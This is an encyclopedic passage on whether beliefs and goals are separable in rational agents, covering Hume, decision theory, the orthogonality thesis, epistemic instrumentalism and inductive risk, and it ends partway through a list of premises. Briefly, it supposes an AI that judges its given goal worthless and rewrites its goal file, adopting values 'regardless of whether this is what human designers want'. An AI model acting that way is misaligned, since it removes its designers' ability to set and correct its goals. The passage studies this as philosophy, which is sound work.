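# Epistemic norms and the separation of beliefs from goals in capable reasoners

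## Beliefs, goals and the claim that they vary independently

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers commonly describe an agent (anything that acts to bring about some outcomes and avoid others) as a set of beliefs plus a set of goals. The beliefs represent how the world is, and the goals represent how the agent wants it to be. On this description, evidence corrects the agent's beliefs but doesn't change its goals, so an agent that learns more gets better at pursuing what it wants without wanting anything different. Much moral philosophy since the eighteenth century rests on some version of this division, as does much of the thinking about what advanced AI systems might do. But an agent also needs standards for forming beliefs, including some view of what counts as evidence, some starting assumptions, and a way of choosing which questions to investigate. Philosophers disagree about where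 those standards belong in the division, and about whether the division is still tenable once they are taken into account.

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose one final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, is that there be as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. Suppose the machine is also a superb scientist. It studies metallurgy because better wire makes more paperclips, and astronomy because asteroids contain iron. A bad laboratory result will change its estimate of a wire's strength, which is a belief, but no laboratory result bears on its preference for more paperclips over fewer, which is a goal. Its interest in metallurgy looks like a goal too, but the machine would drop it if metallurgy stopped helping to make paperclips. It is harder to say whether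 the machine's expectations about a new alloy before any testing, or its standard for how many trials are enough, are beliefs or goals.

### Two kinds of mismatch

The usual way of distinguishing beliefs from goals goes back to an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" would not fix it. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes, and crossing out the word is the right correction. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit: a belief ought to fit the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world fits it. A paperclip maximiser that finds fewer paperclips in the warehouse than it expected should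 lower its count, but the shortfall gives it no reason to want fewer paperclips.

David Hume had drawn a similar but more sweeping distinction two centuries earlier. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that we use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover causes and effects, but that neither motivates us by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and learning that one thing causes another doesn't move him to act if he cares about neither. Hume concluded that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." He also argued that a passion, unlike a judgment, is not a copy of anything, so anger can no more be true or false than being over five feet tall can. By the same reasoning, a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger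 scratched has made no error of reason, provided his factual beliefs are correct.

Desires can still depend on facts. In Hume's example, someone who craves a fruit for its flavour stops craving it on learning that it tastes foul. The craving depends on a false belief about the fruit, but the underlying desire for good flavours does not change. Evidence changes derived desires like this craving all the time, so the modern claim concerns only final goals. It is much less clear how anyone could tell, in a real creature, which desires are derived and which are final.

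Later in the *Treatise*, Hume complained that writers on morals slip from sentences joined by "is" to sentences joined by "ought". He called it "altogether inconceivable" that the second kind could be deduced from the first. Most twentieth-century readers took him to mean that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes narrower readings. On one of them, Hume meant only that nobody could first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice without feeling approval and disapproval.

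The modern argument about AI can rely on a weaker assumption than any of these. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky assumes only that an agent can answer some factual questions without ranking anything as better or worse. He offers "How many paperclips would this policy produce?" as an example. But an agent that answers such questions well seems to follow a norm like "you ought to believe what the evidence supports", which is also an "ought" claim.

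### Credence, utility and a snapped wire

Decision theorists represent both beliefs and goals with numbers. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. A utility function ranks outcomes numerically according to an agent's preferences. In the standard model, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out, an agent revises its credences by conditionalisation, which means that its new credences equal its old ones conditional on what it has learned. It then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each.

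Suppose the paperclip maximiser gets one unit of utility per paperclip and must choose between two wires. Ordinary steel will certainly yield 1,000 paperclips. A new alloy will yield 3,000 if it is sound and none if it is brittle, and the maximiser's credence that it is sound is 0.4.

Expected utility of steel = 1,000

Expected utility of alloy = (0.4 × 3,000) + (0.6 × 0) = 1,200

So it picks the alloy. But suppose it first bends a sample, and the sample snaps. A sound alloy survives the bending nine times in ten, and a brittle one survives three times in ten.

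Credence that the alloy is sound, given the snap = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.09

The alloy's expected yield falls to about 260 paperclips, so the machine goes back to steel, though its utility function has not changed. A paperclip minimiser with the same credences, which must run one batch or the other, picks steel before the test and the alloy after it. This illustrates how beliefs and goals can vary independently, since the two machines learn the same thing and revise their credences in the same way but make opposite choices both times.

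The example also shows how a machine with no curiosity could be good at science. Yudkowsky concedes in the Arbital entry that an efficient agent has to decide which experiments to run, and that this decision seems to require some ranking. He answers that the goal can supply the ranking. A maximiser can expect 1,540 paperclips if it bends the sample before choosing and 1,200 if it chooses without testing, so the test is worth 340 paperclips to it. The minimiser would also value the test at 340, in paperclips avoided. The test would have no value to an agent that cared only about sand.

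The machine's starting credence of 0.4 is a prior, a credence held before the evidence in question arrives. Experience with earlier alloys may have suggested it, but the machine had priors about those alloys too. The rule it used to revise 0.4 to 0.09 is an epistemic norm, a standard for forming, keeping or revising beliefs. The most familiar such norm is "Proportion belief to the evidence."

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an urn of 300 balls, 100 of them red and the rest green or blue in unknown proportion. One norm, the Probability Coordination Principle, ties credences to known objective probabilities, so the credence in drawing red should be 1/3. The probability of drawing green is unknown. The Indifference Principle, which spreads credence evenly over possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish, would also give green 1/3, but the textbook leaves open whether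 a rational agent must accept that principle. An agent that starts with a credence of 1/2 in green and 1/6 in blue breaks no law of probability. So the standard model already contains rules about which credences to have, in addition to credences and utilities. Those rules are not findings about urns, and they do not look like things the agent wants either.

### Orthogonal, convergent or oblique

The best-known statement that beliefs and goals vary independently is the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom describes intelligence and motivation as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. A very stupid system might lack the memory for a very complicated goal, but Bostrom treats that as a weak constraint.

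Bostrom deliberately defines "intelligence" narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand, because the man could still predict and plan superbly, which is enough for the thesis. He treats moral facts the same way. Even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This is a good defence against moral objections, but it helps less with epistemic ones, because Bostrom's definition includes prediction, which requires priors and standards of evidence.

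Even defenders of the thesis restrict it. According to Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, it is false "taken literally", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants above all to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it became intelligent. Armstrong excludes such goals, along with goals so complicated that the agent would spend decades checking what they are, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. He argues that anyone who denies this must hold that, for some goal, even a rich human society strongly motivated to achieve it could not do so effectively. That seems hard to believe of a goal such as making paperclips. But the argument concerns which agents could exist, and Armstrong says explicitly that he is not trying to show that goals and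 intelligence vary freely over time, so whether an agent would keep its goal as it grew more intelligent is a separate question.

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry gives a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form is that an agent can be as intelligent as one likes and still pursue "any kind of goal". The strong form adds that such an agent involves "no extra difficulty or complication" beyond working out how to achieve the goal. He imagines aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wants paperclips without being paid faces the same problem, so it should be able to do as well. The strong form would be false if the unpaid agent needed a defect that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that defect made it a worse planner than the people working for the aliens.

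*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* restates the claim more cautiously, saying that training a system until it is very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including human welfare. This weaker claim could be true even if many combinations of goal and intelligence were impossible, and it is the one people need for most practical purposes.

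The opposite view is that goals converge as intelligence grows. A current version, in *Against Coercion* (2026), holds that if moral values are objective, and intelligent beings can discover them much as they discover mathematical truths, then an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt them "regardless of whether this is what human designers want". Both conditions are large assumptions. Even if moral values are real, the paper gives only "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about them, because it remains open what the values are and how anyone discovers them.

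In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the assumption behind such hopes. This assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, is that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias end up with the same beliefs, values and plans. They reject it for facts as well as values, arguing that what people call facts depends on epistemic norms that are "just as culturally contingent as any other kind of norm". If so, even beliefs need not converge, although their convergence seemed the safest part of the familiar picture. Their evidence is that people everywhere rely on inherited know-how they do not understand, and that many disagreements outlast education and debate. This is decent evidence that people inherit standards of evidence from their culture, but weaker evidence that those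 standards are equally good, since a brittle wire snaps whatever people believe about it. Leibo and colleagues themselves still separate disputes that better information might settle from disputes between incompatible worldviews.

Jessica Taylor, formerly a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds a position between orthogonality and convergence and calls it the obliqueness thesis. Taylor rejects both the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases and Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality. On this view, agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that converge with intelligence and values that are independent of it. Much of what is in them changes as they get smarter, but without converging across agents. Taylor's arguments draw on priors that no evidence settles, the difficulty of inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour, and what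 happens to a goal when the agent's concepts change. Taylor's rough guess was that intelligence and values lie about three degrees apart, which is very close to convergence, though Taylor admitted not knowing exactly what the number measures.

### Three claims that travel together

The claim that beliefs and goals are separate can mean any of three things, and an argument against one may not count against the others. Difference is the claim that beliefs and goals play different roles. Separability is the claim that an agent can be divided into parts, with its beliefs in one and its goals in another. Independence is the claim that any goal can be combined with beliefs of any quality and still be reflectively stable, meaning that the agent would keep the goal after examining it and being free to change it.

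Honeybees show how Difference can hold where Separability fails. A returning bee's dance both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees to it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that a bee watching the dance forms one inner state that both represents the nectar's location and directs the bee there, rather than combining a separate belief about nectar with a desire for it. The two roles remain distinct because they can fail in different ways. If the nectar has gone, the state is wrong about the location, and if the wind blows the bee off course, the bee has failed to fly as directed.

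Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar case about much larger minds. Evolution gave animals many local selectors spread throughout the organism, such as the taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry, rather than a separate "value" module. Large language models, he argues, pick up human values and knowledge together from the same text, and choose words that are likely to be both correct and acceptable. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, but this conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. If a model learned its facts and values together, Separability may well fail for that model, but this does not rule out an equally capable model with other values. On Heylighen's own account, a model trained on the writings of people with different values would have absorbed those values instead.

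He also argues that an agent guided by one detached utility function would be overwhelmed by possibilities, because only a large set of built-in values would let it pick out the ones worth considering. If he is right, intelligence requires having many values, but a further argument is needed to show that they must be good.

Separability can also hold where Independence fails. An AI's goal could be stored in its own file, so that an engineer could replace it without changing anything the AI knows. If the new goal were what Bostrom calls "an urgent desire to be stupid", the AI's goal and knowledge would still be separate, but the AI would not stay intelligent for long. A defender of orthogonality can dismiss this case because the goal is contrived, as Armstrong does. It would be harder to dismiss a case in which the AI reflected on an ordinary goal, judged it worthless and rewrote the file.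 *Against Coercion* predicts something like this for a moral agent in a world with objective values.

Refuting Difference or Separability would not necessarily refute Independence. Bostrom allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, but which could still pursue any goal with great skill. Orthogonality, or something close enough to worry about, might still hold for such a system.

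What AI developers can hope to design depends on whether Separability holds. Armstrong observes that orthogonality is trivially true of a system whose utility function is a distinct component of the program, because an engineer can replace that function at will. He adds that neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings do not work like that. Giving a system the right goals and letting it learn the facts is a sensible plan if the goals have their own component, but it may not be possible otherwise, since training that teaches the system about the world could also change what it pursues.

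Independence affects what happens after a system is built. According to the Arbital entry, two practical beliefs depend on orthogonality: that people could build a nice AI, and that if they botch the attempt, the AI will not become nice by itself. Someone who expects goals to converge on the good would be happy to give up the second belief. But Independence could also fail in the other direction. The same entry reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, assigns significant probability to the idea that only some goals can be stable under reflection in powerful AI systems, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. In that case, better reasoning would make a system less likely to keep good goals, so its designers could rely less on the goals they gave it as it reasoned more carefully.

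## Whether standards of evidence depend on what the believer wants

When the sample of alloy snapped, the paperclip maximiser cut its credence that the alloy was sound from 0.4 to about 0.09. Its goal might explain why it ought to take any notice of snapped samples, since ignoring them would mean making fewer paperclips. The goal might also determine how low the credence has to fall before the machine stops treating the alloy as sound. Someone could accept either suggestion and reject the other, but both would make goals part of what seemed to be a matter of belief alone.

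### Evidence as a means to an end

Epistemic instrumentalism is the view that epistemic norms bind an agent only because following them serves its goals. On this view, "Proportion belief to the evidence" is like "Keep the blades oiled" in being sound advice for anyone whose goals it serves and having no force for anyone else. Müller and Díaz's *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* attributes part of the view's appeal to its needing nothing more mysterious than means and ends. The view is also simple, because it treats reasons for belief as the same sort of thing as reasons for action. Christopher Cowie's *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity* (2014) argues that following the evidence is useful and that people also have reason to do it, which would look like a coincidence unless the usefulness explained the reason. An opponent could reply that truth explains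 both, since evidence points towards truth and true beliefs tend to be useful.

Instrumentalists have to say which goals give rise to epistemic reasons, and Worsnip, in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, raises a problem for each candidate. A general desire to believe truths would cover all subjects, but few people have one, and anyone who did would have a reason to count the unicycles in Mexico City. Particular curiosities, such as wanting to know when a café opens, are common but cover very little. Practical goals cover more, but they blur the line between epistemic reasons and other reasons. Suppose a worker with an anxiety disorder gets good evidence that she may lose her job. Believing it would prompt her to look for another one but also set off her anxiety. If all reasons for belief come from practical goals, she has a reason to believe it and a reason of the same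 kind not to, and she has to weigh them against each other. But in an ordinary sense of "ought", the evidence settles what she ought to believe, and her anxiety is irrelevant.

### Learning how the film ends

The best-known objection to instrumentalism is in Thomas Kelly's *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). Kelly doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and has no goal that a true belief about it would serve. Yet if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has as strong a reason to believe it as if he had gone looking. Kelly's other example is harder for an instrumentalist to explain. Someone who plans to see a film and doesn't want to know the ending overhears a stranger describe it. Believing the stranger frustrates one of the film-goer's goals and serves none, yet the remark is as good a reason for belief as it would be for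 anyone else.

In Worsnip's example, hardly anyone has a reason to collect evidence about how many unicycles there are, but a person who is shown strong evidence that there are 5,327 has a strong reason to believe it. So goals might determine which questions are worth investigating without affecting what a person should believe once they have the evidence.

Müller and Díaz presented laypeople with cases in which someone receives evidence about a matter they don't care about. In one, Nancy has no desire to know the official state beverage of Delaware, but a reliable friend grabs her by the shoulders and tells her that it is milk. Participants generally shared Kelly's verdict that people in such cases have reason to believe what they hear. But a significant number found it hard to accept that the belief served none of the person's aims. This helps instrumentalists, because the verdict may depend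 on aims that participants assumed the person had.

In *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, Sharadin (2016) asks why we should expect everyone to have a reason to follow the evidence if that reason depends on each agent's idiosyncratic interests. Several instrumentalists answer by identifying an interest that Kelly overlooked. Hilary Kornblith argued that choosing well requires accurate information, even when the choice is between two toasters, so people have an interest in forming beliefs reliably whatever their goals are. Mark Schroeder argued that beliefs are connected, so an error about the number of Jupiter's moons could lead through other errors to trouble buying shoes. Michelle Dyke argued that a community has epistemic aims, which give its members reasons even if they don't personally share those aims.

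None of these arguments fully accounts for the film-goer. Kornblith's point supports a general policy of following the evidence, but Worsnip asks why a generally useful policy should bind someone when following it predictably serves no goal. The chance that Jupiter's moons will affect anybody's shoes is so small that it could supply only a very weak reason, and Kelly's reasons are strong. In *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) objects to the appeal to groups on the grounds that a community could benefit from some false beliefs among its members, and that it is unclear what someone alone on a desert island ought to believe.

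Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen disputes the verdict itself. Anyone's evidence supports countless propositions like "either grass is green or the moon is paper", and nobody is at fault for never having considered them. He concludes that evidence by itself only permits belief. Belief is required when there is also a practical reason to settle the question, such as the possibility that a lawn treatment might be harming the environment. Worsnip agrees that people needn't clutter their minds. But he argues that once someone is considering a question with decisive evidence in view, they must have some attitude towards it, and the only permissible one is belief. The film-goer, who has just heard the ending, is in this position.

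The version that Worsnip considers perhaps the best treats epistemic reasons as hypothetical. On this version, the film-goer has an epistemic reason to believe the stranger in the sense that she would have a real reason to do so if she wanted the truth about the ending. This gives the right verdict, but too easily. One could define a "counter-epistemic" reason in the same way, as a reason she would have if she wanted to believe falsehoods, yet nobody criticises film-goers for neglecting such reasons.

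Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, tries to explain why epistemic norms seem to bind always and everywhere, without trying to show that they do. He starts with health, which helps with so many things, such as careers and love affairs, that people accept "it's healthy" as a sufficient reason without asking what the health is for. They are nearly always right to, though a person in constant agony whose only goal is to end it would be an exception. Willoughby calls health an embedded goal, meaning that it serves so many other goals that the reasons it gives barely change as a person's wishes do. He counts accuracy as another because following the evidence usually takes little effort, even a trivial fact might matter one day (Delaware's state beverage could come up on a quiz show), and someone who ignores evidence when nothing is at stake may be unable to follow it when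 something is. This is a good explanation of why epistemic reasons seem so robust, but it requires accepting that in some odd cases a person has no real reason to believe what the evidence clearly shows, which is the conclusion Kelly originally found incredible.

### One falsehood for many truths

Kelly's objection is about goals that people actually have. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) attacks a broader family of theories. These theories explain all epistemic norms in terms of the goals of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, whether or not a given believer has those goals. Berker reports that epistemologists who agree on little else assume some theory of this kind.

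Suppose an atheist scientist can get funding only from a religious organisation that gives grants only to believers. The scientist is a poor liar, so will get the money only by sincerely believing in God. The research would then produce many true beliefs on important subjects and remove many false ones. Judged by truths gained and errors avoided, believing in God would lose little and gain much, but nobody thinks the belief would be justified.

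Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons, for instance by letting a doctor kill one healthy patient to supply organs to five others. Berker objects that truth-goal theories likewise ignore the separateness of propositions. Everyone accepts some trades between persons in ethics, but Berker argues that no such trade is acceptable with beliefs, because whether a belief is justified never depends on its effect on beliefs about other matters.

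The scientist's bargain depends on future discoveries, so one could try to block it by counting only the truths a person believes now. Berker replies with a paradox of three equally plausible propositions, exactly one of which is false. Someone who gets tired of the puzzle and goes back to believing all three gains two truths for one falsehood at the same moment. Yet the right response is to suspend judgment until one of the three looks weaker than the others. Giving falsehoods more weight doesn't help for long, since in a paradox with enough propositions, believing them all is again a net gain.

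Gélineau answers that the trade arises only if true beliefs are goods that add up, as pleasures do for a utilitarian. Someone who explains justification by truth can instead judge each belief separately, by whether the way the person formed it was likely to lead to the truth. The scientist's belief in God fails this test, however much good research follows from it. This seems a fair defence of the connection between justification and truth, but it isn't much use to an instrumentalist. Gélineau acknowledges that his account describes the structure of epistemic norms and leaves open why anyone should obey them. The instrumentalist wanted goals to supply that reason, and ordinary goals do add up, as two paperclips serve the goal of a paperclip-making machine better than one.

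Worsnip uses the same kind of case against instrumentalism. An angel offers perfect discernment about everything else to anyone who will believe that 2 + 2 = 5. It might well make sense to get oneself to hold this one belief for the sake of many true ones, but the belief would still be irrational. A paperclip maximiser able to edit its own beliefs would presumably accept the offer if doing so meant more paperclips. Its goal can therefore give it a reason to acquire a belief, which is different from a reason to think the belief is true.

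### Norms that come with believing

If goals don't give evidence its authority, either something else does or evidence has no authority. Worsnip compares belief with fear. A large tiger that is baring its teeth and preparing to pounce merits fear, even if tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack frightened people. In the same way, evidence shows that a proposition merits belief, whatever the consequences of believing it. Worsnip calls this relation fittingness and takes it to be normative in its own right.

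Instrumentalists tend to find this mysterious. Worsnip points out that their own basic principle has the same form: when believing something would further your goals, you have a strong reason to believe it. Instrumentalists also need facts about what the evidence supports to determine which beliefs following the evidence would recommend, and they don't claim that goals create those facts. This is a good reply, but it shows only that both sides rely on an unexplained basic principle.

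A different tradition looks to the nature of belief, which philosophers often describe as aiming at truth. On one version, it is part of the concept of belief that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. The main argument for this starts from how people deliberate. Someone wondering whether to believe that it will rain simply wonders whether it will rain, and doesn't consider the advantages of believing it. A built-in norm of truth would explain why. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, reply that it explains this only if people always try to do what they consider correct, and weakness of will shows that they don't. If the claim is merely that people usually consider only the truth when they deliberate, an ordinary disposition to respond to evidence explains it just as well. Their objection leaves open whether belief has such a norm, but it removes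 one of the main reasons for thinking it does.

Carter, in *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, takes the aim more literally and treats a belief as an attempt, like a shot at a basket. A shot can go in, show good form, and go in because of the good form. Likewise, a belief can be true, be formed competently, and be true because of that competence, which is what Carter takes knowledge to be. Some beliefs aim at truth without the believer intending it, such as a driver's belief that a car has just passed. In a considered judgment, the thinker intends to get the answer right through competence and not by luck. So epistemic norms do depend on aims, but unlike the goal of making paperclips, which a thinker can lack, these aims belong to anyone who believes or judges, whatever else they want.

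Carter's norms evaluate beliefs without telling anyone what to believe. An assassin's shot can be excellent as a shot even though nobody should have taken it. For Carter, calling a belief justified is a similar evaluation, like calling a sharp knife a good knife, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to hold the belief. Norms about which questions deserve attention do tell people what to do, but Carter assigns those to the ethics of inquiry. Worsnip objects that the comparison with sport fails because a proposition can merit belief, whereas a basketball doesn't merit being shot. Both deny that a person's practical goals affect whether a belief is justified, but they disagree about whether "justified" implies "ought".

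Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, goes further than either, arguing that people often ought to seek the truth, but always for moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic reasons. Doctors have a duty to find out what cures diseases, but this doesn't require a special category of norms for belief, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't require one for cars. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief when no such reason applies, as with the names of the kings of ancient Assyria. He compares calling a belief unjustified to calling a chess move weak. A weak move is a problem only if winning matters, and a player who doesn't care about winning, and whose opponent would be miserable to lose, has no reason to avoid one.

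Papineau also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer but feels well and never takes the simple test that would reveal it, which spares him a good deal of misery. If his unfounded confidence is a distinctively epistemic offence, it should be possible to ask how much misery would outweigh it, and Papineau doubts that the question makes sense. This is a real difficulty for anyone who holds that epistemic norms bear on what to do overall. The example is less informative about belief, because what John neglects is a test. If he had seen a positive result and still believed he was healthy, it would be much harder to say that nothing was wrong with his belief, however comforting he found it.

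Even if instrumentalism is right, a paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist have nearly the same reasons to follow the evidence. Both need to know how much weight a wire will bear, and Kornblith's argument about toasters applies to anyone who has to make choices. Some of the uses of accuracy that Willoughby lists, such as earning other people's trust, might not matter to a solitary machine, but it would still benefit from the most basic one, that accurate beliefs help with almost any task. The exceptions are goals that involve the agent's own ignorance, like the film-goer's. Instrumentalism therefore supports Independence, because nearly any goal leads to the same standards of evidence, and nothing in those standards counts against the goal.

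If epistemic norms are instead categorical, meaning that they bind a believer regardless of what it wants, then at least one "ought" applies to the maximiser that doesn't come from its interest in paperclips. That is a problem for the view that every "ought" comes from a desire. But this "ought" concerns only what to believe, so the machine can comply fully and still make paperclips. To threaten Independence, someone would have to show that a categorical "ought" also governs what the machine wants. Worsnip's view allows for this, since he counts desire among the attitudes that can be fitting or unfitting. Perhaps paperclips don't merit desire for their own sake, but that would need a separate argument, as would the claim that a good reasoner would drop an unfitting desire.

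### How much evidence is enough

Goals could determine how much evidence a reasoner needs even if they have nothing to do with the authority of evidence. William James noticed in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that believers have two conflicting aims, gaining truths and avoiding error. As Berker explains, someone who cared only about gaining truths could believe every proposition, while someone who cared only about avoiding error could avoid believing anything. James thought that stressing only the avoidance of error showed a "preponderant private horror of becoming a dupe". Everyone has to balance the two aims, and people with the same evidence can balance them differently.

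If a true belief is worth T, a false one is worth −F, and having no belief is worth 0, then the expected value of believing a proposition with credence *c* is *c*T − (1 − *c*)F. This is positive when *c* is greater than F / (T + F). Someone who cares equally about gaining truth and avoiding error should therefore believe whatever is more likely than not, while someone who cares nine times as much about avoiding error should wait for a credence above 0.9. Evidence about the proposition itself doesn't show which of them has the right attitude to error.

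The philosopher Richard Rudner tied the standard of evidence to practical harm, rather than to temperament as James had. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. If accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, then so is making judgments about what matters. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

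The threshold follows from comparing expected losses. Let *a* be the loss from accepting the hypothesis if it is false and *r* the loss from rejecting it if it is true, and assume that correct decisions involve no loss.

Expected cost of accepting = (1 − *c*) × *a*

Expected cost of rejecting = *c* × *r*

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *c*)*a* is less than *cr*, which rearranges to:

*c* > *a* / (*a* + *r*)

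The probability threshold for accepting a claim is the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the sum of the harms of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it. If passing a dangerous drug as safe is nine times as bad as withholding a safe one, the threshold is 0.90. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so making both mistakes a thousand times worse does not change the threshold.

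The paperclip maximiser has a threshold of this kind although nobody programmed one into it. If it wrongly treats the alloy as sound, it loses the 1,000 paperclips that steel would have yielded. If it wrongly treats the alloy as brittle, it makes 1,000 paperclips instead of 3,000, a loss of 2,000. Its threshold is therefore 1,000 / (1,000 + 2,000), or one third, which is why it used the alloy at a credence of 0.4 and gave it up at 0.09. A manufacturer of lift cables might have the same credences but require 0.99 or more before using the alloy, and so would have refused it both times.

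### Reporting the number instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave others to combine those probabilities with their own judgments of how bad each error would be. He added that scientists often have no single measure of an error's harm to use, because the harm depends on how the hypothesis is applied. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and contamination would be far worse if it went to children. The standard model of decision likewise has no step at which an agent accepts a hypothesis.

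Thresholds can also lead a reasoner to accept inconsistent propositions. In a version of Berker's paradox with eleven equally plausible propositions, exactly one is false. Each has a credence of 10/11, or about 0.91, so a reasoner with a threshold of 0.90 accepts all eleven while knowing that they can't all be true. With a threshold of 0.99, the same thing happens with 101 propositions. A reasoner that uses only credences avoids this inconsistency by giving each of the eleven propositions a credence of about 0.91 and giving zero credence to all of them being true together.

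Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who announces that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 accepts another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9, and somebody has to decide that the evidence for that is good enough. Jeffrey's side can answer that having a credence doesn't involve accepting a claim about it. The maximiser's 0.4 is just the number by which it multiplies 3,000. This answer seems right for an agent making its own decisions, but it is less convincing for a scientist who publishes a figure, because publishing is an act, the figure may be misleading, and other people will rely on it.

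Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) identifies a harder problem earlier in the process. It examines studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide whether each slide of rat liver showed a malignant tumour, a benign one or none, and experts who examined the same slides at different times disagreed. Calling doubtful slides malignant makes needless regulation more likely, while calling them benign makes it more likely that a dangerous chemical escapes regulation. These decisions are already in the data by the time anyone calculates a probability. Jeffrey's reasoner could in principle keep a separate credence for every slide. But if the doubts are connected, thirty slides that might each be benign or malignant give more than a billion combinations, so an agent with limited time and memory has to classify some slides without tracking every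 possibility.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that scientists may use values to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but may not treat those values as evidence. Wanting a strong alloy can be a reason to run another test, or to stop testing, but it isn't evidence that the alloy is strong. This is consistent with Difference, because the value and the evidence play different roles even when a single decision depends on both.

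Pragmatic encroachment is the more radical view that practical stakes affect whether a person knows something, and on some versions whether a belief is justified. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) gives the example of Hannah, who is deciding on a Friday whether to put off a trip to the bank until the next day. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If it doesn't matter when she makes the deposit, Stanley says, she knows that the bank will be open. If a large bill is about to come due, she doesn't, though her memory is the same. Critics reply that she knows in both cases, but should check anyway if the bill is about to come due. Even if Stanley is right, Hannah could have the same credence in both cases, so her goals would affect whether she knows the bank will be open without affecting how likely she thinks it is.

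A threshold that depends on goals is compatible with Independence, since a maximiser, a minimiser and a maker of lift cables can each calculate their own threshold from the same credences. But it can undermine Separability in any agent that stores conclusions without the probabilities behind them. Suppose the paperclip factory records "alloy sound" in its files at a credence of 0.4 and doesn't keep the figure. If new owners convert the factory to making lift cables, its goal will change, but its files will still contain a conclusion that was good enough only for paperclips.

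## The argument that every factual claim relies on an "ought"

Epistemic instrumentalists and their opponents disagree about why anyone should follow the evidence, but both sides treat a factual claim as separate from the standard for believing it. Jessica Taylor, who proposed the obliqueness thesis, argues against this separation. She claims that every "is" claim relies, openly or not, on at least one "ought" claim, so nobody can reach an "is" without already accepting an "ought". This argument runs in the opposite direction to the one Hume criticized, in which writers slide from "is" to "ought".

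### The plate on the desk

Taylor sees a plate on a desk and believes that it is there. The natural justification, "I can see it", adds little to the impression of a round, plate-like thing, which is what needed justifying. To avoid this circularity, Taylor argues that the visual system's function is to provide accurate information about nearby objects, that it is working well, and that it produced the impression of a plate, so there is a plate. Taylor says that a claim about the visual system's function is close to a claim about what it ought to do, and may be the same thing.

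The claim that the visual system is working well also needs support. Taylor could point out that sight and the other senses present a coherent world with few anomalies. But Taylor can check this only by trusting memories of how coherent the world has been. Nobody can test all their faculties at once, because any test uses some of them. Even understanding the sentence "there is a plate on my desk" requires trusting whatever connects words with concepts.

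The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reflective agent that justifies a factual claim must take the claim's source to be working properly.
2. Often the source is the agent itself, for instance its eyesight, memory or reasoning.
3. An agent that relies on itself to perform a function is committed to performing it well.
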